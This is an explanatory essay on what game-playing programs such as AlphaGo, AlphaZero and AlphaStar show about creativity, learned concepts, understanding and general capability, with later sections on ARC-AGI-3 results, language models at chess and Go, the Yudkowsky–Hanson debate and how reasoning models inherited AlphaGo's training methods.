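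Success would show that the program had learned something general about invisible units, but that could still be a rule such as "if something unseen attacks, build a detector". To test for reasoning about consequences, researchers would need a case where the usual rule gives the wrong answer. For example, they could design a map on which AlphaStar's normal layout of factories would trap its own units. A program that works out a building's effects before placing it should choose a different layout in the first game, while one that follows its usual rule should keep trapping its units until it is trained further.

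In both tests, the researchers should score what the program builds rather than whether it wins, because a program with fast control can win despite a bad decision. They could also examine the network's activations, as others have done with networks that play Sokoban. If the program predicts an attack from the air, some of its activations should represent that attack, and changing them to represent a ground attack should make it build different defences.

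Tests that remove a strategy from training take a lot of computation because they require training a new agent. DeepMind trained each of the 12 agents in AlphaStar's league on 32 specialized processors for 44 days. The factory test would take much less computation, since it needs only an existing agent and a new map.

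## New moves, learned concepts and understanding

People who think game-playing programs do more than match patterns often point to moves that no expert expected. Such moves have led to three separate claims: that the programs produce something new, that they have concepts people can learn, and that they understand the game. Experts can judge whether a move is new and good. To find out whether a program has learnable concepts, researchers have to look inside the network or try to teach its concepts to people. Whether a program understands the game depends partly on what "understanding" means.

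### Move 37

The most famous example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side nearer the centre. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Players generally avoided fifth-line shoulder hits because they let the opponent build territory along the fourth line. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but Hassabis says the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about 100 moves later.

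Google said after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Google Arts & Culture quotes a professional player who says this estimate came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It was probably the output of the policy network, which had learned to predict moves in human games.

AlphaGo could still choose the move because its tree search also evaluates the positions that a move leads to. These evaluations were apparently favorable enough for the search to keep returning to the move. The policy network alone would almost certainly have played something else.

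Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes his conclusion: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, still held that AlphaGo had to be creative to play a game as complex as Go.

### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games but won the fourth with a move that Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37. At move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). AlphaGo had held a strong position until then, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), but it replied with a mistake and lost after 180 moves.

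In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur inferred from this low probability that the search had barely examined the wedge before Lee played it. That would explain why AlphaGo did not prevent the move, but not why it then misjudged the position. Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could devote its whole search to what came next. Yet according to tweets from Hassabis, reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. The delay resembles one seen in KataGo, which rates a large ring of its stones as safe until just before the opponent captures it.

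### What an unlikely move shows

AlphaGo could have found move 37 by matching patterns even if no human would have played it, which weakens one argument that the program does more than match patterns. The estimate of how likely a human was to play the move measures only how far it departs from patterns in human games. AlphaGo also learned from millions of games against itself, and a network can pick up patterns there that people never noticed. Even with search turned off, AlphaGo Zero's network, which trained without human games, chooses a different move from professionals about half the time.

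The claim that no human would have played the move is also doubtful. Two games later, Lee himself played a move that was just as unlikely. The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to one particular move, and most positions have many unlikely moves. If 200 legal moves each had that probability, a player would choose one of them about twice in every 100 turns. The idea was not entirely new, either. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the time of the match, one player pointed out that the professional Takemiya had pressed opponents down from even higher, on the sixth line.

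The move seems fairly ordinary by the standards of later programs. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one exchange first and then the same move. Researchers could check what probability KataGo's network gives the move without search. If the probability is high, even a pattern matcher in the strict sense could have played it.

Move 37 shows that AlphaGo's search could override a strong preference the network had learned from people. It is much weaker evidence that AlphaGo foresaw what the stone would do 100 moves later. AlphaGo's quick playouts continued to the end of the game, but a simple pattern matcher chose the moves in them, so they are unlikely to have followed the real course of play. More probably, the value network had learned that stones in such places tend to help.

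### Creativity and trying out moves in the mind

In *What was so great about Move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant asked whether AlphaGo's extensive search made the move less creative, and another replied that they would first have to define creativity. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition, which counts an idea as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Move 37 easily meets this definition. Boden also distinguished between combining familiar ideas, finding something new within an existing way of thinking, and transforming the way of thinking itself.

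Halina, a philosopher at Cambridge, asks whether AlphaGo also reaches its moves in a creative way, and borrows a test from research on animals. In one experiment, ravens saw food hanging from a perch on a long string. To get it, a bird had to pull up some string, hold the slack under its foot and repeat. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then carried out about 30 steps without an error. Researchers who credit such birds with insight think the birds first try out the actions in their minds.

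Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is comparable because it happens before the program commits to a move, can reveal that a promising move leads to a loss, and can examine moves that the policy network does not recommend. AlphaGo can therefore evaluate a move without having experienced its effects in a real game.

A doubter could object that programmers wrote AlphaGo's search procedure and supplied the rules, whereas nobody told the raven how strings work. The best reply is that where an ability came from is a separate question from what it does, and animals also owe some of their abilities to evolution. In one respect the case for AlphaGo is stronger, because its designers know that it tries out moves, while researchers have to infer that birds do something similar. A crow called Betty became famous for bending a wire into a hook to fetch food, but biologists later discovered that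 wild crows of the same species make hooked tools naturally, so Betty may have been following a routine.

Insight in animals also seems to require general knowledge that the animal can apply to an unfamiliar problem, such as knowledge of what rigid or flexible objects can do. Halina finds nothing like this in AlphaGo. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player scores extra for occupying all four corner points. A human player can adapt to this rule at once, but AlphaGo cannot. Halina concludes that AlphaGo has one of the two main ingredients of insight.

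Nevertheless, Halina credits AlphaGo with transforming how people think about Go, a kind of creativity that many thought AI could not achieve. According to a traditional proverb, the second line is "the route to defeat", but players now attribute to AlphaGo a standard sequence of repeated second-line moves, called the giant crawl. AlphaGo also often left a local exchange before professionals thought it was finished.

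But only people's way of thinking changed. AlphaGo went on using the same search and the same kinds of evaluation. A lookup table containing all of its moves would have changed human Go just as much. Halina could answer that Boden defines a way of thinking by the group of people who share it, so AlphaGo did transform one. That seems right, but the claim is then about the influence of AlphaGo's moves, which is little evidence of how the program found them.

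### What Go players learned, and what StarCraft players ignored

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure tension, meaning how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, they drew a network of groups of stones and contested areas. They linked two of these strongly if adding a stone at random tended to change KataGo's prediction of who would control both. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many parts of the board are closely linked, so that a single move can affect several of them.

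Tension in professional Go games peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, and in the middle of the game they leave almost as much unsettled as Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. They have not simply copied where programs put their stones, since they play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than earlier professionals did.

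AlphaGo cannot be the whole explanation, because the rise began after 2008. Cerioli and colleagues note that this was soon after the first Go programs to use Monte Carlo tree search appeared. But no program beat a professional in an even game until 2015, so professionals probably had little to learn from those early programs, and something else may have started the change. Cerioli and colleagues also summarize other studies that make the link with AlphaGo more convincing. These studies found that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo's match and then settled down. They also connect AI with better and more novel moves, though players have converged on fewer patterns.

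AlphaStar had less influence on StarCraft II. It often built more workers than players considered useful, but professionals did not adopt the habit. Workers gather resources, and each extra one adds less once a base has enough. The habit drew much discussion because it looked like a discovery. Spare workers might, for example, replace those lost in a raid or move straight to a new base.

The extra workers may have helped only a player with AlphaStar's precise control, or they may not have helped at all. Training that rewards winning can leave bad habits in a program that wins for other reasons. Professionals could not easily test the habit themselves because DeepMind never released AlphaStar, whereas a Go player can use KataGo at home to analyze a strange move and try out replies. A new habit is not necessarily a discovery, even in a program that usually wins.

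### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program's moves can teach people something even if the program has no corresponding concept. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict the parts of the position score in an old version of Stockfish, such as threats and material (the value of each side's pieces), along with 116 concepts they programmed, such as whether a player has two bishops.

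The team trained separate probes for every layer of the network and for many points in its training. For most of the measured concepts, they used 100,000 positions from human games to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. AlphaZero never saw these games in its own training.

Many human concepts turned out to be readable from the network, and they appeared in a fairly consistent order:

- For about the first 32,000 of a million training steps, the probes for many concepts did poorly in every layer.
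- After that, their accuracy rose quickly through the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. The later layers may choose the move or compute things that the team did not test for.
- After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers. Its score for threats also became less closely related to the network's activations as AlphaZero grew stronger.

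AlphaZero seems to have learned something close to the textbook ideas and then partly moved away from them. It may have developed better versions, in which a piece's value depends more on the position, or it may have stored the same information in a form that simple probes cannot detect.

In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, so the network may already have been taking the capture into account. This could be a simple form of look-ahead, or the network may just have learned that an exposed queen is bad.

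McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only correlations. But an untrained network's activations and the board alone generally gave much worse predictions of the concepts, so AlphaZero's training produced this information. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it did not learn the concepts by imitating people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The probes could only find concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for something in the activations that distinguished them. They represented a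 concept as a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, and found it by solving

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and of a rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one after every move. Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

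This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, they checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time on positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

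They then checked whether each concept was new to people, using the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. A concept passed if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This test removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates. Passing shows only that human games express a concept less well, so some human may still have had the idea.

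Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports the results. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so the percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

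| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, most players would develop a bishop to a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brings it back. The pawn move creates a small weakness near Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose the natural move, but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the solution. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

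All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the players might have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its willingness to give up material for space, rather than the particular concepts. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in their notes on the final puzzles they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

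The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero is better evidence that the concepts are real, because it did include a comparison with unrelated positions. The grandmasters' results make it plausible that people can learn the concepts too.

Language models can now put some of the ideas behind a program's moves into words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked models why one chess move was better than another. The models had to write a short test, called a motif, that was true of positions after the better move and false of positions after the worse one. When asked directly, the models often picked irrelevant details, such as a black pawn on a particular square.

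Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of motifs that are more common in winning positions, such as having two bishops against one. They chose the motifs that best fitted each pair of moves and tested them on three types of new position, including positions that followed the better move at first but lost the advantage later. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three types. The average score for Anthropic's model Fable 5 rose from 3.1 to 29.6 percent. The method also found useful concepts in Go.

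Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations and preferred those from the new method in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes 50 percent. Press and Golubev acknowledge that even a good explanation of this kind does not show how the program chose the move. The experiments on AlphaZero provide more evidence about its concepts because they use its activations.

### Can a program understand a game it does not know it is playing?

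The philosopher John Searle would not have accepted any of this as understanding. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following written rules, without understanding the answers. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it only manipulates symbols according to rules. Someone could likewise do AlphaGo's arithmetic by hand and announce the resulting moves without finding out that the numbers were about a game.

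The usual reply is that the person in the room is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that a person could memorize all the rules, becoming the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But that person might be unaware of running a process that does understand Chinese, just as people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, emphasized that human skill depends on having a body, living among other people, and being in situations that matter to the person in them. Lee had a reputation to defend and knew what losing would mean, while AlphaGo had nothing at stake and did not know there was a match. This is a real difference, but it does not prevent AlphaGo from understanding Go itself, because a player who did not care about winning could still know exactly why a group of stones was dead.

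According to *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time instead of bundling them into a single concept of mind. On this approach, a program could understand king safety or the value of a queen without knowing what a game is. Researchers could test each concept separately by checking whether the network represents it, whether changing that representation changes the program's moves, and whether the program applies the concept correctly in unfamiliar positions.

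AlphaZero's network passes the first of these tests for many chess concepts. Schut and colleagues have some evidence on the second, since the network solved more puzzles that called for known strategic ideas when they strengthened its representations of those ideas. KataGo does badly on the third when judging large rings, so its grasp of when a group is safe is useful but incomplete. Passing all of these tests would not satisfy Searle, because his argument applies equally to a program that does.

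## What skill at a game says about general capability

AlphaZero's chess network cannot use anything it has learned about king safety to play Go. Some people have still taken the success of these programs as a sign that general AI is close, while others have dismissed it as irrelevant. Both groups tend to confuse what a training method can do with what a trained program can do.

### A general method and a specialized agent

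AlphaZero's method is fairly general. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a system that taught itself several two-player games from scratch. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, so each agent mastered only one. The chess network, for example, takes an 8 × 8 board as input and assigns probabilities to chess moves, so it cannot take a Go position as input.

The method is also limited because it needs exact rules, a full view of the board, a clear result and an easy way to play millions of games. MuZero removed the need for rules, and Ataraxos handled hidden pieces, but each still needed the other conditions.

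A programmer could join AlphaZero's three networks with a few lines of code that recognize the board and pick the right network. The combined program would play three games at a superhuman level but be no better prepared for a fourth. The number of games an agent plays is therefore a poor measure of its general capability, which depends on how well it handles new ones. Similarly, a June 2026 DeepMind report does not count AlphaGo as general AI because the system is superhuman in only one domain, according to i-SCOOP.

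### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet built his definition of intelligence around new tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knows and how much it practises. Without the weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula comes to

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

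*GD* is generalization difficulty, the share of a good solution that the training examples do not supply. *P* is priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before training, and *E* is experience, the relevant information it takes in during training. Chollet measures all three by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the required result. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so the formula is more useful for thinking about comparisons than for calculating scores.

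A system can become skilled through heavy practice and still score low. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two systems both reach a skill of 1 at a task and both have priors of 0.1. System A practises on nearly every case that could come up, so its experience is 0.9 and its difficulty only 0.1. System B sees a few examples, so its experience is 0.3 and its difficulty 0.5. A scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and B scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25. Heavy practice lowers A's score twice, because it adds to A's experience and also leaves less to work out, which is the effect the dense-sampling argument describes.

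The game programs look much more like A. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, about 100 times the estimated 50,000 in Lee Sedol's lifetime. The gap is larger for Dota 2. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) compares OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play with the single-digit number of years a professional spends learning the game, a ratio of at least 5,000.

Neither ratio exactly fits Chollet's formula, because his *E* counts only information that is both relevant and new to the system. The millionth game with a familiar opening contains very little of that. The ratios also change as methods improve. Ataraxos became a better Stratego player than DeepNash with about one thirty-fourth as many games.

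### Is the comparison with people fair?

Counting only a professional's 50,000 games leaves out most of the practice behind human skill at Go. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that humans also took centuries to learn Go, with experts teaching children from an early age, whereas AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge.

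If a million people each play 50 games of Go a year, they play 25 million games in total, since each game has two players, and they pass AlphaGo Zero's total in about ten weeks. Human players as a group have surely had more practice than AlphaGo Zero. On this view, it would be fairer to compare the program with the whole history of Go than with Lee.

Chollet's formula counts what evolution provided as part of *P* (priors), but only as far as it is relevant to Go, and humans didn't evolve to play Go. What a teacher provides counts as part of *E* (experience). A proverb that sums up a thousand games counts as one short piece of information, however many games it took to discover. That seems reasonable if the question is how well a single learner uses what it receives. Learning from a sentence is also an ability in its own right, and AlphaGo Zero doesn't have it.

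The objection still weakens the comparison, because nobody knows how strong Lee would have become in 50,000 games with no teachers, books or strong opponents, though he would probably have been much weaker than a professional. The programs clearly learn less efficiently than a person who grows up in a culture that plays Go, but we can't tell from the numbers how much of the difference comes from the brain and how much from the culture.

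Comparisons of how efficiently AI and people learn also depend on whether they count games or time. AlphaGo Zero needed far more games than a person but only three days of training. For predicting how soon AI could take over a kind of work, the training time may matter more, provided that the work can be simulated. The number of attempts matters more in work such as surgery or diplomacy, where no one can practise on millions of real cases.

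*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. One could also object that a person who learns slowly but ends up with deep insight is still intelligent. These objections matter less for judging general capability, which here means the ability to become competent at unfamiliar tasks.

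### Agents trained on many games

DeepMind's AdA (2023) was an early effort to train an agent to handle new tasks. It practised on an enormous variety of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, with several attempts at each. Its reward depended on all the attempts together, so it could gain by using the early ones to find out how the task worked. After training, AdA adapted to new tasks in the same world about as quickly as people did. Its weights no longer changed, so it must have adapted through its memory of earlier attempts.

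SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, combines a game-playing agent with the language model Gemini. It sees the screen of a 3D video game and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. DeepMind reported that it could carry out instructions in some games it had not been trained on. But a person supplied the instructions, so these tests provide little evidence of whether it could work out the aim of an unfamiliar game.

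### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet helped design a test of that ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games that the foundation invented for the purpose. Each appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

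The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the number a fairly good human tester took. Credit for beating the human is capped. A program that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth only one-fifteenth of the total, so trying things at random earns almost nothing.

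In March 2026, the best results were 0.50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for xAI's Grok 4.20. In five-level games, a program would score 0.5 percent if it completed only the first level each time and took nearly four times as many actions as the human.

Part of the problem was memory. A model plays through a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that controls a model's tools and what it remembers between requests. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did about three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard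 setup.

Much larger gains followed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September, scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between turns. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run also used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize.

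The higher score is probably closer to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, though the foundation has good reasons to be wary of special harnesses. In its own tests, one that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0 on another. People had put the strategy into that software, whereas OpenAI's adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, only lets the model keep its own earlier work. The standard setup is a bit like making a person leave the room after every move and continue from notes, but it is useful for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface.

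In April, the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation were still "well outside our reach". Within five months, the best model had surpassed most human testers on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which test efficient adaptation but not innovation of that kind.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a general agent in a sense that AlphaZero's networks are not, because one set of weights can learn many games it has never seen, in about as many actions as a person. Its intelligence in Chollet's sense is harder to judge, because a language model starts with an enormous store of knowledge, which makes its *P* very large, and it may also have practised on similar games. The foundation describes how a developer could repeatedly have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the test is new. It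 suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' standard colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it.

The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful, but outsiders cannot tell what GPT-6.2 Astra practised on. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called that model's predecessor impressive. He felt vindicated because it wrote down the rules of each game as a compact symbolic model, much as he had long argued AI systems should. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

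Any set of puzzles is also a limited test of general capability. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that the foundation's earlier tests had a very specific structure, in which each puzzle had one correct answer and the solver had to find the simplest rule that produced it. ARC-AGI-3 is broader, because a player has to explore and can win in different ways. Still, every game has a definite winning condition that a computer can check, which plenty of ordinary work, such as running a school, does not have.

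### Language models at chess and Go

General-purpose language models can be bad at games that specialized programs mastered years ago. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* compared three kinds of position, 500 of each. Known positions had come up at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Unusual positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the strangest positions, the researchers scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board.

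They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows two of the newer models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Average loss measures how much worse a move made the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counts as 1,000.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves (%) | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss |
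|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.2 | 14 | 2.2 | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 207 | 17.0 | 434 |
| Scattered pieces | 51.6 | 729 | 72.0 | 830 |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows how a bishop moves should be able to move it legally anywhere. The small chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained did much better on a different kind of strange board. Faulty notation accounts for nearly half of Claude's answers that the researchers counted as illegal, but the general pattern also appeared when they read the moves in another notation.

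With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss in positions with scattered pieces fell from about 850 to 299, which is still like giving away a knight every move. In known positions it fell to 12. The researchers conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each additional word improved play by a smaller percentage in stranger positions. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since the absolute improvement was largest in the strangest positions, and those positions may simply be harder. Leela Chess Zero, the specialized program they used for comparison, had an average loss of about 4 on its best type of position and 54 on its worst.

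Results on Go problems are similar. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Kimi, Qwen, MiniMax, DeepSeek, GLM and Gemini families on 600 life-and-death problems, in which a player has to find the one move, or one of a few, that saves or kills a group of stones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.0 percent of the easy problems when it could choose from four moves, where guessing would give 25 percent, but only 19.0 percent of the hard ones when it had to find the move itself. Kimi-K2.5, the best open model on the easy problems, fell from 52.0 to 4.4 percent.

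The researchers also turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered. They scored each tree on how early the right move appeared and how much of the search went into wrong moves. Most models scored closer to an unguided tree search than to KataGo. A model that writes pages about a Go problem may therefore be looking ahead, but without the guidance a policy network provides about which moves to consider. The measurement is less reliable for Gemini, which shows only summaries of its reasoning.

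Training a language model on Go does not necessarily fix this. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) studied LoGos, a model with 7 billion weights that recommends and explains moves. They asked it whether a move would put a group in atari, leaving the group only one liberty. Then they shifted one stone so that the same move no longer did. The model got both versions right in only 14.6 percent of 1,000 pairs, and in 58.1 percent it answered "atari" both times. It also did worse with larger groups. The model may have learned what a group in danger usually looks like without learning to count its liberties.

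All these tests predate GPT-6 or leave it out, so they may understate what current models can do. They still show that a system can have either general capability or skill at a particular game without the other. Leela plays well in bizarre chess positions but can do nothing else. GPT-5 could write an essay on chess but often failed to make a legal move when it had no time to reason.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

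In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialized parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. It had become stronger than earlier versions with a simpler design and without using centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had pulled far ahead. In about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He said that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that even a narrow program should not have improved like this if progress had to be slow and piecemeal.

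Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He said most useful software combines so many tools that managing the complexity is the main difficulty, and he saw no sign of this changing soon. He suggested looking at how complex the broadest systems are, since one narrow success could not settle the question.

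Large language models now provide some evidence for each side. They have broad abilities although their basic design is fairly simple, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But much of that breadth comes from text that people wrote, so the models depend on the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. No laboratory is far ahead of the others either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the front. Yudkowsky was right that human knowledge of Go was no obstacle to a program that could practise by itself. But this doesn't mean a program could learn medicine or law in the same way, because the facts of those fields can't be worked out from a short list of rules.

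AlphaGo's superhuman play did not show that general AI was near. Go was hard for people, but it had everything that AlphaGo's method needed, so success there was good evidence only about other tasks with the same features. The models of 2026 got their breadth from a source that AlphaGo never used, so they don't vindicate the reasoning of someone who predicted rapid progress in 2016 because of AlphaGo.

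### What later systems took from AlphaGo

Any game program with a tree search does more than match patterns, so it cannot be dismissed as a guide to general AI on the grounds that it only matches patterns. Even if a program did only match patterns, the method that trained it could still work elsewhere, as reinforcement learning has since done in mathematics and programming.

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one common way of training them, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each answer. For a solution *y* to a problem *x*, training pushes the weights in the direction that raises

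(*r* − *r̄*) · log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r̄* is the average over all attempts. If one attempt in four is correct, it gets a weight of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. This is nearly the rule that trained AlphaGo's policy network on wins and losses, and it can likewise reward a bad argument that happens to end in a correct answer.

Any problem with a reliable check can serve as a game. Tests can check code, and a known answer or a program that verifies proofs can check mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning among the model's main ingredients, and the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. A model can't retrieve the proof of an open problem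 from its training data, because no one has found one yet.

AlphaGo learned from results that a computer can check, and that method turned out to be a guide to one important part of later progress. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any field where the model has enough background knowledge and exact feedback is available. Marcus likewise expects them to do best where answers can be verified, and Go fits both descriptions.

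AlphaGo Zero's method of starting from random weights did not carry over to models that write mathematical proofs. A model with random weights would practically never write a correct proof by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining on human text makes some attempts succeed, much as imitating human games did for AlphaStar. Self-play is also harder to reproduce in mathematics. A Go program can always play a copy of itself, which is an opponent of about the right strength. Mathematics problems have no opponent, so developers have to find problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model, or get a model to write them.

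Tree search has had mixed success in language models. DeepSeek's researchers tried it while developing R1, a 2025 reasoning model, but gave it up. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 word fragments at each step, compared with about 250 moves in Go, and the researchers struggled to train a value network to judge unfinished arguments. Most reasoning models instead explore alternatives in the text they write, going back when a line of argument fails. These models learned to do this in training, whereas AlphaGo's programmers built in its search.

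Search is still used more fully where a computer can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for proofs in the formal language Lean, using a network to suggest steps and a tree search to try them. It helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In its post for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind argues that the way to general AI is to combine Gemini's broad knowledge of the world with AlphaGo's search and planning.
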